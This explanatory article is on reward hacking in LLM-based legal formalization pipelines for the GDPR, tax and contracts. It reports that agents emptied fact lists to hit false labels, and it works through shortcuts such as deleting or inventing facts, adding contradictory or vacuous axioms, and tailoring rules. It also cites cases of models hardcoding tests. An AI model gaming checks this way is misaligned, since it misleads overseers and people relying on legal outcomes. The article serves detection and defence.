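# Reward hacking in legal formalization pipelines: how agents can empty the extracted facts to reach a labelled outcome

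## How a legal formalization pipeline turns a case into an outcome

Legal formalization translates legal rules and the facts of a case into a form that a program can evaluate. A statute becomes a set of formal rules, and a description of events becomes a list of formal facts. A program then applies the rules to the facts and returns an outcome, such as "the contract is voidable" or the amount of tax due. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law wrote such rules by hand for decades. Many now use large language models for the translation, usually in a pipeline, a sequence of steps in which each uses the output of the one before. Separate AI agents (language models that carry out a task with some independence) often run the steps.

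Legal formalization pipelines combine a language model with a rule engine because language models read prose well but are less dependable over long chains of deduction, which a rule engine can carry out mechanically even though it cannot read prose. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), for example, a model receives the text of the tax statutes and of a case, and writes a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A solver runs the program and computes the tax. If the program produces no output in the right format or runs for more than ten seconds, the system counts as having declined to answer.

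The solver's answer can be no better than the facts it receives. Scoring a pipeline only on whether its final outcome matches a label, the outcome recorded as correct for that case, leaves those facts unchecked. An agent can then score well by deleting or altering facts instead of extracting them, which is a form of reward hacking. How this could work depends on how the program uses a fact and what it does when one is missing.

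### From a scenario to true or false

In 2026, researchers built a pipeline with all the usual parts for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. A drafting agent takes one article of the Regulation and writes a short scenario in prose, a rule tree that restates the article as formal conditions and exceptions, and a list of the scenario's facts that bear on those conditions. A deterministic evaluator, a program with no language model, applies the rule tree to the facts and returns true or false. Four verifier agents then score the whole sample and send feedback that the drafting agent uses to revise it. Samples whose combined scores clear a threshold go forward, some of them to human reviewers.

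The rule tree and the fact list are intermediate outputs, so a person who looks only at the pipeline's answer never sees them. In this design, one drafting agent writes the story, the law and the facts, so a misreading in one can easily recur in the others. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) divides the work differently for Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when processing personal data is lawful. A model drafts the rules from a single fixed prompt, legal and programming experts correct them, and a separate team invents the test cases and encodes their facts. This is slower, but the people who encode the facts cannot also rewrite the rules.

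### What the evaluator computes

The GDPR pipeline writes its rules for Pythen, a Python framework for legal reasoning. *PYTHEN* (Nguyen and Satoh, 2026) defines a rule with four fields. The field "p" holds the proposition that the rule defines, "conditions" lists other propositions, and "op" is either ALL or ANY. The field "exceptions" lists propositions that defeat the rule even when its conditions hold. The facts of a case are a list of propositions that count as true.

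To decide whether a proposition holds, the evaluator works backwards from it. It checks the exceptions first, and if any holds, the proposition is false and evaluation stops. Otherwise, it checks the conditions. All of them must hold if the rule uses ALL, and at least one must hold if it uses ANY. If a condition has its own rule, the evaluator repeats the procedure for that condition, so the rules form a tree. For propositions without rules, at the bottom of the tree, the evaluator only checks the fact list.

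In symbols, let F be the fact list and V(x) the value of proposition x. For an x that has no rule, V(x) is true exactly when x is in F. For a p with conditions C and exceptions E:

- under ALL, V(p) is true exactly when V(c) is true for every c in C and V(e) is false for every e in E;
- under ANY, V(p) is true exactly when V(c) is true for at least one c in C and V(e) is false for every e in E.

Nguyen and Satoh take the two operators from Python's built-in all() and any(). The operators inherit Python's convention for empty lists, where all() returns true and any() returns false. Under that convention, a rule with ALL, no conditions and no exceptions would hold in every case.

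The software's PyPI page, *PYTHEN*, gives an example from contract law. A contract is voidable if a party was a minor, unless the contract was for necessities, and a party is a minor if aged below 18. When a 16-year-old buys a luxury item, the fact list has one entry (age below 18) and the evaluator returns true. When a 17-year-old buys food, the list has a second entry (contract for necessities) and the evaluator returns false. Logicians call reasoning defeasible, or non-monotonic, when adding a true fact can overturn a conclusion in this way. Most statutes need such reasoning because they have exceptions.

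### Article 20 as a rule

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. In the words of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a person may receive personal data "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass them to another company. The right applies where the processing rests on consent or a contract and runs by automated means. As a Pythen rule it comes out like this:

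| Field | Content, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Proposition | The person has a right to data portability under Article 20 |
| Operator | ALL |
| Condition 1 | The person has requested portability |
| Condition 2 | The data are that person's personal data |
| Condition 3 | The processing rests on consent or a contract |
| Condition 4 | The processing is automated |
| Exception | Portability would adversely affect the rights of others |

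In a constructed case, Mara pays for a music-streaming service, which keeps her playlists on its servers under the subscription contract. She asks for the playlists in a machine-readable file so that she can move to a competitor, and the service sends her a PDF instead. An accurate extraction yields four facts, one for each condition. The evaluator first checks the exception, which does not hold because no rule defines it and it is not in the list of facts. It then finds all four conditions in the list and returns true, meaning that Mara has the right. The PDF does not affect the result, because the rule concerns whether the right exists, not whether the service has respected it.

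The rule omits parts of Article 20. The article covers data that a person "has provided to a controller" (whoever decides how and why to process the data), but none of the rule's four conditions requires this. If Mara asked for a taste profile that the service had computed about her, the rule would still return true, although it is hard to describe such a profile as something she provided. The rule also lacks the article's exception for processing necessary for a task in the public interest. Both omissions make the rule less faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which formal rules and facts match the source text. The facts of a case can be perfectly faithful even when the rule is not, and vice versa.

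### What a missing fact means

Mara's fact list didn't mention the rights of others, so the evaluator treated the exception as false. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything that is not stated in the facts and does not follow from them counts as false. Inferring that a statement is false because it cannot be derived is called negation as failure.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which an unstated proposition is unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a rule that a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The record shows that the service has passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. Given the same facts and rule, the answer to "may it go into production?" is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown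 under the open-world assumption. The local closed-world assumption falls between the two, treating absence as falsity only for the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete.

Legal systems have a good reason to treat unproved facts as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. Courts have to decide on incomplete evidence, and the burden of proof determines who loses when a fact stays unproved. PROLEG, the Prolog-based legal language that inspired Pythen, grew out of a Japanese theory of how judges do this. *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) shows how an exception in PROLEG becomes an extra condition in Prolog, of the form "and it is not derivable that the exception holds". Without that convention, a claimant would have to disprove every conceivable exception to win.

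Under this convention, a missing condition can make the outcome false, and a missing exception can make it true. The reader cannot tell from the outcome whether the case text lacked the fact or the extraction step left it out. If the drafting agent had overlooked the contract between Mara and the streaming service, the evaluator would have returned false, the same result as for someone who has no contract.

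Other evaluators can return a third answer. A logic solver that does not use the closed-world assumption can test whether the rules and facts imply a claim and whether they imply its negation. If the claim follows, the result is entailment; if its negation follows, the result is contradiction; if neither follows, the result is neutral, which corresponds to "unknown" in ClosureBench. A missing fact tends to produce a neutral result, so the omission is visible in the output.

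Using the words does not guarantee that behaviour. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. For some of its tax questions, it requires programs that print "Entailment" if a goal succeeds and "Contradiction" if it does not. This is negation as failure, because a claim that merely cannot be proved is labelled a contradiction. The template for immigration appeals likewise prints "Accepted" if the program can prove eligibility and "Dismissed" otherwise. Unlike Pythen, however, it separates out one kind of missing information. If the program calls on a kind of fact that it nowhere defines, Prolog raises an error, and the template prints a message about missing information.

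### Where the label comes from

Pipelines come in two designs, which differ in whether someone already has an answer to compare with the computed outcome.

In a computed-label design, the evaluator's result becomes the label. The GDPR pipeline broadly works this way. Its agents write a scenario, rules and facts, and the pipeline records the resulting true or false with the sample. No agent can see the label while writing the facts, because it does not exist yet, and there is no outside answer to match. The verifier agents do see the outcome, but they have to judge the sample on its merits.

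That protection lasts only while the outcome is undecided. A drafting agent that writes a scenario around a yes-or-no question can settle the answer before it writes any facts, and the expected answer then works as a label. Agents in the GDPR pipeline distorted the formalization to reach labelled outcomes, for example by extracting no facts at all when the label was false.

A label-gated pipeline starts with a label from a court, an agency or an earlier dataset, and keeps an output only if its answer matches that label. Dou and colleagues built the reference programs for DeonticBench this way. OpenAI's o3 model writes the statute and the case as a Prolog program, and a solver runs it. The program passes if it runs within 20 seconds without errors or warnings and prints the recorded answer. If it fails, the model gets its code and the solver's output and may try once more. A second failure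 removes the case from the collection. Human experts also checked a sample of the programs.

The gate needs access to the label, but the pipeline can withhold it from the model that writes the program. The prompt templates that Dou and colleagues publish contain the statutes, the case and the question, but not the answer, and the housing-law template includes an instruction not to hardcode the result. A retry can still reveal the label indirectly. Suppose a program for a tax question with two possible answers runs without error and prints "Entailment", and the pipeline then requests another attempt. A model that sees the solver's output could infer that the label is the other answer. It could not infer this from a retry after a crash.

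The case text can also reveal the outcome. Published immigration appeals contain the agency's analysis, which usually makes the result obvious. For these cases, Dou and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, rewrite each decision as a narrative of the facts, leaving out the reasoning and the result. People then revised the narratives.

Access to the label matters because knowing the outcome changes how facts are found. Nguyen and colleagues note that in legal practice, a judge or juror needs the facts to reach an outcome, while a lawyer may look for the "beneficial facts" that lead to the outcome a client wants. Lawyers do this openly, and an opponent can supply what they leave out. An extraction step with access to the label is in the lawyer's position but has no opponent, and the downstream evaluator treats the extracted facts as if a judge had found them.

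### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used for training, selection or evaluation without doing the task that the measure stands for. It is primarily a term from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding good results. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it for models that settle on unintended solutions with a high reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies it more widely, to any agent that gains reward through weaknesses in the evaluation process. The wider sense is more useful here because a label gate that only filters outputs can still let a bad formalization through, even though no model is being trained.

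In the familiar example from programming, a model has to write a function that solves a general problem, and test cases check the function on a few inputs. The model writes code that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs, so every test passes but the function is useless on anything else. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that deliberately leaves room for this, found models hardcoding answers to test cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cases in which models changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the stored answer that the evaluators used to check their work.

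*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. A label-gated legal pipeline is open to the last of these even if the agent can't see the label or reach the evaluator. The task is to render the statute and the case faithfully, but the gate measures agreement with the label, and the agent writes the facts on which that agreement depends.

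## How emptying the facts produces the labelled outcome

The developers of the GDPR pipeline saw agents empty the fact list to reach a false label, but they mention this only in a discussion of clumsy rule trees and don't say how often it happened. The examples below are therefore constructed, based on the evaluators' published semantics. They show which labels an agent could reach by changing the facts, not how often agents do so.

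### The 32 fact lists of Article 20

The Article 20 rule contains five propositions: four conditions and one exception. Each can be present in or absent from the fact list, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists. The rule returns false for the 16 lists that contain the exception and for 15 of the other 16, which lack at least one condition. It returns true only for the list with all four conditions and no exception.

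Suppose the label for Mara's request for her taste profile is false. An accurate extraction lists all four of the rule's conditions, so the evaluator returns true. The honest repair is to add the missing condition, that she provided the data, to the rule. But an agent that controls only the facts can pass the gate by dropping one or more of the four, which it can do in fifteen ways. Dropping all four takes the least work, because the agent doesn't have to know what Mara asked for or which propositions the rule uses.

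The empty list also passes in cases where an accurate extraction would pass. For a customer who has no contract and never gave consent, an accurate extraction contains three facts and returns false. The empty list also returns false, and the gate gives both the same score.

An ANY rule reverses the proportions. Nguyen and Satoh encode part of Article 17, the right to have personal data erased, as an ANY rule with five conditions, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. Without its exceptions, the rule returns true for 31 of the 32 possible lists of satisfied conditions and false only for the empty list. If a case contains three grounds for erasure, an agent has to delete all three to reach a false label.

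### Why the empty list fits almost every false label

This works for far more than two articles of the GDPR. If every rule in a tree has at least one condition, an empty fact list makes every proposition in the tree false. A proposition without a rule is false because it is not in the list. A rule whose conditions are all such propositions has no true condition, so it fails whether it uses ALL or ANY. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the outcome. Exceptions don't change this, because they can only turn a true proposition false.

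In the notation used earlier, if C is non-empty for every rule and F = ∅, then V(p) is false for every p.

Returning an empty list whenever the label is false therefore works for every statute encoded this way. The share of the score an agent earns by doing this equals the share of false labels in the dataset, however long or difficult the cases are.

### Reaching a true label

Reaching a true label usually takes more care, because the agent has to identify the fact that triggers an exception and delete only that one. In the contract example from Nguyen and Satoh, a 17-year-old's purchase of food is not voidable because it was for necessities. Deleting the fact that it was for necessities changes the result to true. The remaining facts are identical to those for the 16-year-old who bought a luxury item, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the two purchases. Deleting the buyer's age as well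 would change the result back to false.

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Suppose a statute allowed minors to escape even a contract for necessities if the price was exorbitant. Deleting the fact about the price would restore the necessities exception and change the outcome from true to false. In general, if the path from a fact to the outcome contains an even number of exceptions (or none), deleting the fact can only push the outcome towards false. If the number is odd, deletion can only push it towards true. Deleting a fact that appears in several places in the tree can push the outcome either way.

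When the label is true but the rule tree returns false because a condition is unmet, and no exception caused the result, deleting facts cannot help, so the agent has to invent one. One rule tree from the GDPR pipeline made identity verification a condition of the Article 20 right. In law, the right exists without verification, which affects when a company may safely release the data. While verification is pending, the tree therefore returns false on accurate facts for a person who has the right. An agent could reach the correct label by adding "identity verified" to the list of facts. A reviewer can search the case text for that statement and find it missing, but a deleted fact leaves no statement to check.

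Some legal rules depend on something that did not happen. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that consent was given. A rule tree might define "no consent recorded" as an ALL rule with no conditions and one exception, "consent recorded". If the fact list is empty, the exception fails and the empty list of conditions counts as satisfied, so the proposition is true. A company that did record consent would then appear not to have done so. The proof above does not cover this case because it assumes that every rule has a condition.

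The result of an empty fact list depends on how the rule's author writes the negation. In the GDPR pipeline, one rule for Article 9, which restricts the use of health data and other sensitive data, defines "no exception applies" through eight negative conditions, such as "no vital-interests basis". An accurate extraction has to assert all eight as facts, and an empty list returns false. If the drafting agent had listed the eight legal bases as exceptions instead, an empty list would return true. The pipeline's developers object to the eight-condition version because it shifts the burden of proof, but the wording also determines which label an agent can reach by extracting nothing.

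An empty ALL list can also produce wrong outcomes by accident. If a drafting step drops the conditions a rule should have, the rule returns true in every case that no exception covers.

| Situation | Accurate facts give | Label | Smallest change that reaches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL rule, every condition holds | True | False | Delete any one condition |
| ANY rule, several conditions hold | True | False | Delete every condition that holds |
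| Conditions hold, but so does an exception | False | True | Delete the exception and keep the conditions |
| A condition is missing from the case | False | True | Invent the condition |
| "No record exists", but the case has a record | False | True | Delete the record |
| "No record exists", and the case has none | True | False | Invent a record |
| ALL rule with no conditions or exceptions | True | False | None: the rule has to change |

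An empty list would give the same result in the two rows where deletion leads to a false label and in the row where the agent deletes a record.

### Solvers with three answers

A logic solver that can return "neutral" makes a missing fact visible in the output, but an agent can still reach that label by emptying the extracted facts. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a premise P from the contract with a hypothesis H, such as "the receiving party may keep a copy". The answer is entailment if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable (no situation makes P true and H false), contradiction if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and neutral otherwise.

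An empty premise P rules nothing out, so P ∧ H reduces to H, and P ∧ ¬H reduces to ¬H. Both are satisfiable unless the hypothesis H is true or false by logic alone. No ordinary hypothesis about a contract is, so an empty premise makes them all neutral.

Neutral was also the most common label in this dataset, so a pipeline that deleted every premise would score 48% by always answering neutral. The actual pipeline, in which a model translated the contract and the solver Z3 computed the answer, scored lower than that with DeepSeek-V3.2 (45.3%) and Llama 3.1 8B (42.1%), about the same with Qwen2.5-72B (48.3%), and higher with GPT-OSS-120B (60.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.5%). Much of the shortfall came from programs that were still unusable after three repair attempts, which made up 23.6% of DeepSeek's output and 28.7% of Llama's.

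Reaching the other two labels requires a premise with content, but a small one can be enough. In one example, a contract covers all disclosed information, regardless of the form in which it is disclosed or recorded. Wang and colleagues label the hypothesis that confidential information may include "verbally conveyed information" as neutral, because it follows only if speaking counts as one of those forms. Most readers would grant that it does, so an agent that needed the label "entailment" could add this assumption as an axiom, and it would look like ordinary legal common sense.

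The pipeline's prompt encouraged such additions by instructing the model to write out the assumptions that lawyers take for granted. For a clause about returning materials on request, the model added permissions, obligations and survival clauses (terms that outlast the contract) that had no basis in the text. Nothing suggests that it added them to reach a label, but an agent that was trying to reach one could invent assumptions while appearing to follow the same instruction.

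### Contradictory premises

A contradictory premise has the opposite effect from an empty one. Suppose the formal facts include both "the recipient returned every copy" and "the recipient kept a copy", and a rule makes these incompatible. No situation satisfies the premise P, so P ∧ ¬H and P ∧ H are both unsatisfiable for every hypothesis H, which means P both entails and contradicts H. A program that tests for entailment first would always print "entailment", and one that tests for contradiction first would always print "contradiction". Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing the premise on its own and marking the output invalid if the premise contradicted itself.

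A consistent premise can also make a hypothesis vacuously true. In classical logic, "Every copy that the recipient holds is encrypted" is true if the recipient holds no copies. An agent could add the axiom that no copies exist and obtain entailment without any information about encryption. The instructions in *Know Your Limits* prohibited degenerate solutions like this, which assume that something does not exist.

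The shortcuts are simpler in pipelines that use the solver only to check whether a set of formal statements is satisfiable. A satisfiable set remains satisfiable after any deletion, and an empty set is satisfiable too. An agent can therefore reach a "satisfiable" label by deleting everything and an "unsatisfiable" label by adding two statements that conflict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares 950 formal encodings written by language models with reference encodings of the same problems. For 260 of them, the solver returned the same verdict as for the reference, although the two encodings were not logically equivalent. The problems were not legal cases, and the 260 include ordinary mistakes such as reversed comparisons, so the count does not measure reward hacking.

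Self-contradictory encodings can also pass a stricter test. Singh and colleagues treat two encodings as equivalent if each implies the other. Two self-contradictory encodings always pass, even if one leaves out most of the problem, because a contradiction implies everything. The researchers therefore first checked that every reference encoding was satisfiable.

### Amounts of money

Deleting facts is a much less effective way to reach the label when the outcome is a number. Under a hypothetical tax of 20% on income minus deductions, with a minimum of zero, a person with an income of $50,000 and a deduction of $10,000 owes $8,000. Deleting the deduction raises the tax to $10,000, and deleting the income, or both facts, reduces it to zero. The four possible fact lists produce only these three figures, so deletion cannot reach a label of $9,000.

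An agent can still reach $9,000 by changing an amount. It works backwards from the label, finds that taxable income must be $45,000, and records the deduction as $5,000. A numeric label therefore protects well against an empty fact list, unless the correct tax is zero, but not against altered facts. The altered amount does have to be exact, and someone can check it against the case text.

An agent can also bypass the facts. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a model that worked out its answers in prose, then wrote a minimal Prolog program to output them. The training reward checked whether the answer was correct, so such a program received the same reward as one that did the reasoning, while an empty program would have received none. In a tax pipeline, the equivalent would be a program that prints "$9,000" and contains neither the income nor the statute. The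 paper calls this reward hacking, though it differs from fitting facts to a label because the model still had to find the right answer.

### Changing the rules instead

An agent that writes the rules can similarly make the Article 20 rule always true by removing the conditions and the exception, or always false by adding a condition that no fact list will ever contain. It can also write a rule that matches particular cases and assigns each its label. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines a related shortcut, in which models rely on labels for individual instances when the task is to find a general rule.

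A rule change has a wider effect when many cases share the rule. Suppose there are 100 portability cases, 60 labelled true and 40 labelled false. An always-true rule would match the 60 true labels and miss the other 40. If the original rule stays fixed and the agent can see the labels when it writes the facts, it can submit all four conditions for the 60 true cases and an empty list for the 40 false ones. It can then match all 100 labels with two standard lists without reading any of the cases.

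Sharing rules across cases helps expose altered rules, but this protection disappears when each case has its own. In the GDPR pipeline, the drafting agent writes a new rule tree for every scenario, so no other case would expose a rule tailored to one outcome. In the PROLEG project on Article 6, the test cases share one set of rules. An altered rule would have affected several cases at once, and a lawyer could compare it with the article once for all of them. Facts differ from case to case, so a reviewer has to compare each list with its own case.

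### How well models reason about missing facts

All of these shortcuts depend on how the evaluator treats a missing fact. Language models do not always treat missing facts correctly, even when the prompt explains how. ClosureBench, by Belardinelli and colleagues, contains 320 short scenarios from areas such as cloud deployment, hospital access and procurement. Each scenario appears three times with the same facts, rules and question, once each under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, for a total of 960 questions. The prompt states which assumption applies and which kinds of fact are complete.

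In 128 of the scenarios, the facts settle the answer, so it never changes. In the other 192, the core scenarios, a fact is missing, and the answer depends on what is assumed about it. Belardinelli and colleagues count a core scenario as correct only if a model answers all three versions correctly. Under this rule, a program that always treats missing facts the same way would get no core scenario right, even though it would answer 70% of all questions correctly.

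| Model | All questions | Core scenarios | Local assumption, answer "false" | Local assumption, answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

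The last two columns give accuracy on questions where the missing fact belongs to a complete category, so the answer is "false", and on questions where it doesn't, so the answer is "unknown". Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium correctly answered every question in the second group, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the category complete. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so the questions are probably clear. None of the six models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the scores may understate what the strongest current models can do.

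A model that makes this mistake in a legal pipeline might omit an uncertain fact, believing the question will stay open, and the evaluator would then return false. This error would be unintentional. ClosureBench doesn't give models a label to match or reward them for matching one, so its scores measure competence and can't show whether a model would exploit a missing fact on purpose.

The mistakes also affected decisions. In one extension of the benchmark, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record justified a denial, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information in 45.6% of cases, and the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium did so in 21% to 23%. Another extension supplied two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. A legal pipeline can have the same mixture when it combines an official register with a narrative of events.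 DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated a fact's absence from the partial source as proof that it was false in 29.7% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but it left the question open in 14.5% of the cases where the complete source justified a "false".

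## What a matching label proves about the extracted facts

A pipeline's answer can match the label even when its fact list is empty or wrong. The argument that a match therefore says little about the extraction has four premises:

1. The outcome depends on the case text only through the rules and the extracted facts.
2. Many different fact lists produce the same outcome.
3. The agent controls the facts, and it can see the label or infer it.
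4. The pipeline keeps outputs because they match.

A matching label cannot prove that the extracted facts are right, because the evaluator only applies the rules to the facts it is given, and many fact lists lead to the same outcome. If the agent also knows the label and the pipeline keeps only matches, a match becomes likely even when the agent has ignored the case. Designers can hide the labels and stop using them to select results, though they can't change how an evaluator works.

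### The evaluator never reads the case

Two cases with the same rules and fact list get the same outcome, however much their texts differ.

A designer can add a separate step that compares the facts with the text. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with such a step, a legal verifier that judges whether the facts are correct and complete. The pipeline also has a logical verifier, which recomputes the outcome from the rules and facts. It would accept an empty list of facts with a false outcome, because "false" follows from the empty list. The legal verifier could give that sample a low score, but its score makes up only a quarter of the total, and a sample needs an average above 70 out of 100. A sample with 95 from each of the other three verifiers would pass with a zero from the legal verifier.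 Of the 400 samples that passed, human annotators selected 120 to evaluate.

### Many fact lists, one outcome

Researchers in semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into programs, ran into this problem years before legal pipelines used language models. They often train parsers on answers alone, so any program that returns the right answer counts as a success. They call a program spurious if its answer is right for the wrong reasons. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) deals with statements about images, where a program can return only two values. A wrong program can easily return the right one, so spurious programs are a much bigger problem there than in earlier datasets.

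A yes-or-no legal question has the same weakness. For the Article 20 rule, 31 of the 32 possible fact lists produce the answer false, so a match with a false label rules out only one list. A match with a true label identifies the exact list, but does not show whether the case text supports the facts on it.

One sample from the GDPR pipeline would pass a check of its answer alone, even though it has the wrong facts. A company called BrightFit plans to tick its advertising-consent box in advance, make withdrawal harder to find and keep weaker records of consent. The sample correctly answers "false" to the question of whether these changes comply with Article 7. But its fact list mostly describes the existing design, in which the box starts unticked and the company keeps proper records.

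A matching numeric outcome narrows the possible facts but does not determine them. Under the 20% tax used earlier, an income of $50,000 with a deduction of $10,000 produces a tax of $8,000, and so does an income of $45,000 with a deduction of $5,000.

### How an agent can know a hidden label

The agent has to control the facts because its job is to extract them, but the label can be hidden from it. Hiding the label prevents direct copying, although the agent may still be able to work out the answer.

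The wording of a question can reveal its answer. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested models given only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. A legal dataset would have the same flaw if, for example, its writers tended to put "always" or "never" in questions whose answer is no.

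Task materials can also contain clues to the answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to compute a hash, a string of characters derived from other data. An image in the task showed how the correct hash began. The agent invented a constant, with no basis in the task, that made its hash begin the same way. Similarly, an agent might invent a $5,000 deduction because the tax has to come to $9,000.

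A model may also remember the answer from its training data. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reasoners or Translators?* using SARA, a public dataset of 276 yes-or-no questions and 100 calculations in US tax law. They showed each model an original item next to three reworded versions and asked which one came from the dataset. After correcting for the models' tendency to favour certain answer positions, they scored each model from 0% (no better than chance) to 100% (always recognised the original). Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5%, GPT-5.2 at least 63.7% and GPT-4o at least 24.5%.

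A model can recognise a question without remembering its answer, so the researchers also changed numbers in the statutes and the cases and recomputed the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on yes-or-no questions that involve a calculation. In the direct setting the model answers by itself, while in the Prolog setting it translates the case into facts and a solver applies human-written rules to them.

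| Model | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Prolog, original | Prolog, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 70 | 96 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 92 | 80 |

The three newer models lost about 25 points when they answered directly, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which recognised fewer of the original questions, lost nothing. This is consistent with the newer models having partly memorised the answers, but the changed questions may also have been harder, because their false claims miss the correct tax by only 1% to 5%.

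The Prolog scores of the newer models barely changed. If those models had been shaping the facts to fit remembered answers, the new numbers should have lowered their scores. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did get worse at translating, by 10 and 12 points, but they also showed the least sign of having memorised the dataset.

### Selecting for matches

A pipeline that keeps only matches can accumulate wrong facts even if the agent has no access to the labels. Suppose an extractor works on 100 cases. It gets the facts right in 70, and all of those match. It gets the facts wrong on every attempt in the other 30, but each attempt has an even chance of producing the labelled outcome. The first attempt yields about 85 matches, about 15 of them with wrong facts. Retrying the remaining 15 or so cases adds seven or eight matches, all with wrong facts. With enough retries, the match rate approaches 100%, but the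 facts are still right in only 70 cases.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, found wrong reasoning behind some correct answers in a system for logic problems. A language model answers first. If its answer is "uncertain", a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs) tries to settle the question from a formal translation of the premises. The prover changed 378 answers, 326 of them correctly. But 28 of those 326 rested on contradictory premises, from which anything can be proved. The system tries to prove a statement before its negation, so contradictory premises always led to "true". The 28 answers were correct only because the label happened to be "true", and another 41 answers with contradictory premises were wrong.

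On ProverQA, the dataset where most of these cases occurred, rejecting contradictory premises would have raised the share of correct changes from about 79% to 96.4%. It would also have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because 27 of the meaningless proofs matched their labels. A team that compared the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the one that accepts contradictions.

Designers can avoid this by selecting on something other than the label. *CPUNeSy* (2026) includes an example from Chinese contract law in which the system extracts the facts twice and abstains unless the two lists agree. It also checks the facts against the source, which matters because an extractor that always returned nothing would produce matching lists every time. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses a judge that compares each formal statement with the sentence it translates and fails any statement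 with no content. The judge doesn't assess missing statements, so the method measures coverage separately.

### How much ten matches prove

A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to quantify the difference between visible and hidden labels. The reviewer multiplies the prior odds between two explanations by the ratio of the evidence's probability under each. In this constructed example, an honest extractor produces the labelled outcome 90% of the time and misses the rest because of its own mistakes or faulty rules.

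Suppose first that the extractor can see the labels, and that it is either honest or always fits its facts to the label. An honest extractor that matches 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of matching ten times in a row, while the label-fitter is certain to. Ten matches therefore favour the label-fitter by about 2.9 to 1, and a reviewer who started with even odds should now think there is a 26% chance that the extractor is honest. A single miss would rule out an extractor that always fits the label, but not one that sometimes misses on purpose to avoid suspicion.

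Suppose the labels are hidden and half of them are "false". An extractor that always returns nothing matches half the time. Each match favours the honest extractor by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and ten in a row favour it by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

In general, if the rival matches with probability q and the cases are independent, n straight matches multiply the odds in favour of honesty by (0.9/q)ⁿ. The result depends heavily on the rival and on the mix of labels:

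| Rival extractor | Rival's match rate | What ten straight matches favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the facts to a visible label | 100% | The rival, 2.9 to 1 |
| Returns nothing; 90% of labels are false | 90% | Neither |
| Returns nothing; 80% of labels are false | 80% | Honesty, 3.2 to 1 |
| Honest on 60% of cases, returns nothing on the rest; half of labels are false | 74% | Honesty, 7 to 1 |
| Returns nothing; half of labels are false | 50% | Honesty, 357 to 1 |

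An agent that extracts the facts faithfully in only 60% of cases may be the most realistic alternative, since skipping the long or confusing cases saves the most work. Ten matching labels are weak evidence against this possibility.

These figures assume the reviewer knows how many cases matched but not which labels they had. A reviewer who also sees the labels can learn much more. An extractor that always returns nothing can never match a true label under the Article 20 rule, so one match on a true label rules it out. Each match on a false label is slight evidence for the empty extractor, and ten of them with no true labels in the sample would favour it by 2.9 to 1. Developers should therefore report the match rates for true and false labels separately.

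### The score for extracting nothing

A pipeline's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what it would have scored by extracting nothing. Of the 610 contract examples from Wang and colleagues, 295 are neutral, so a pipeline that extracted no facts and labelled every example neutral would score about 48%, higher than two of the five solver pipelines.

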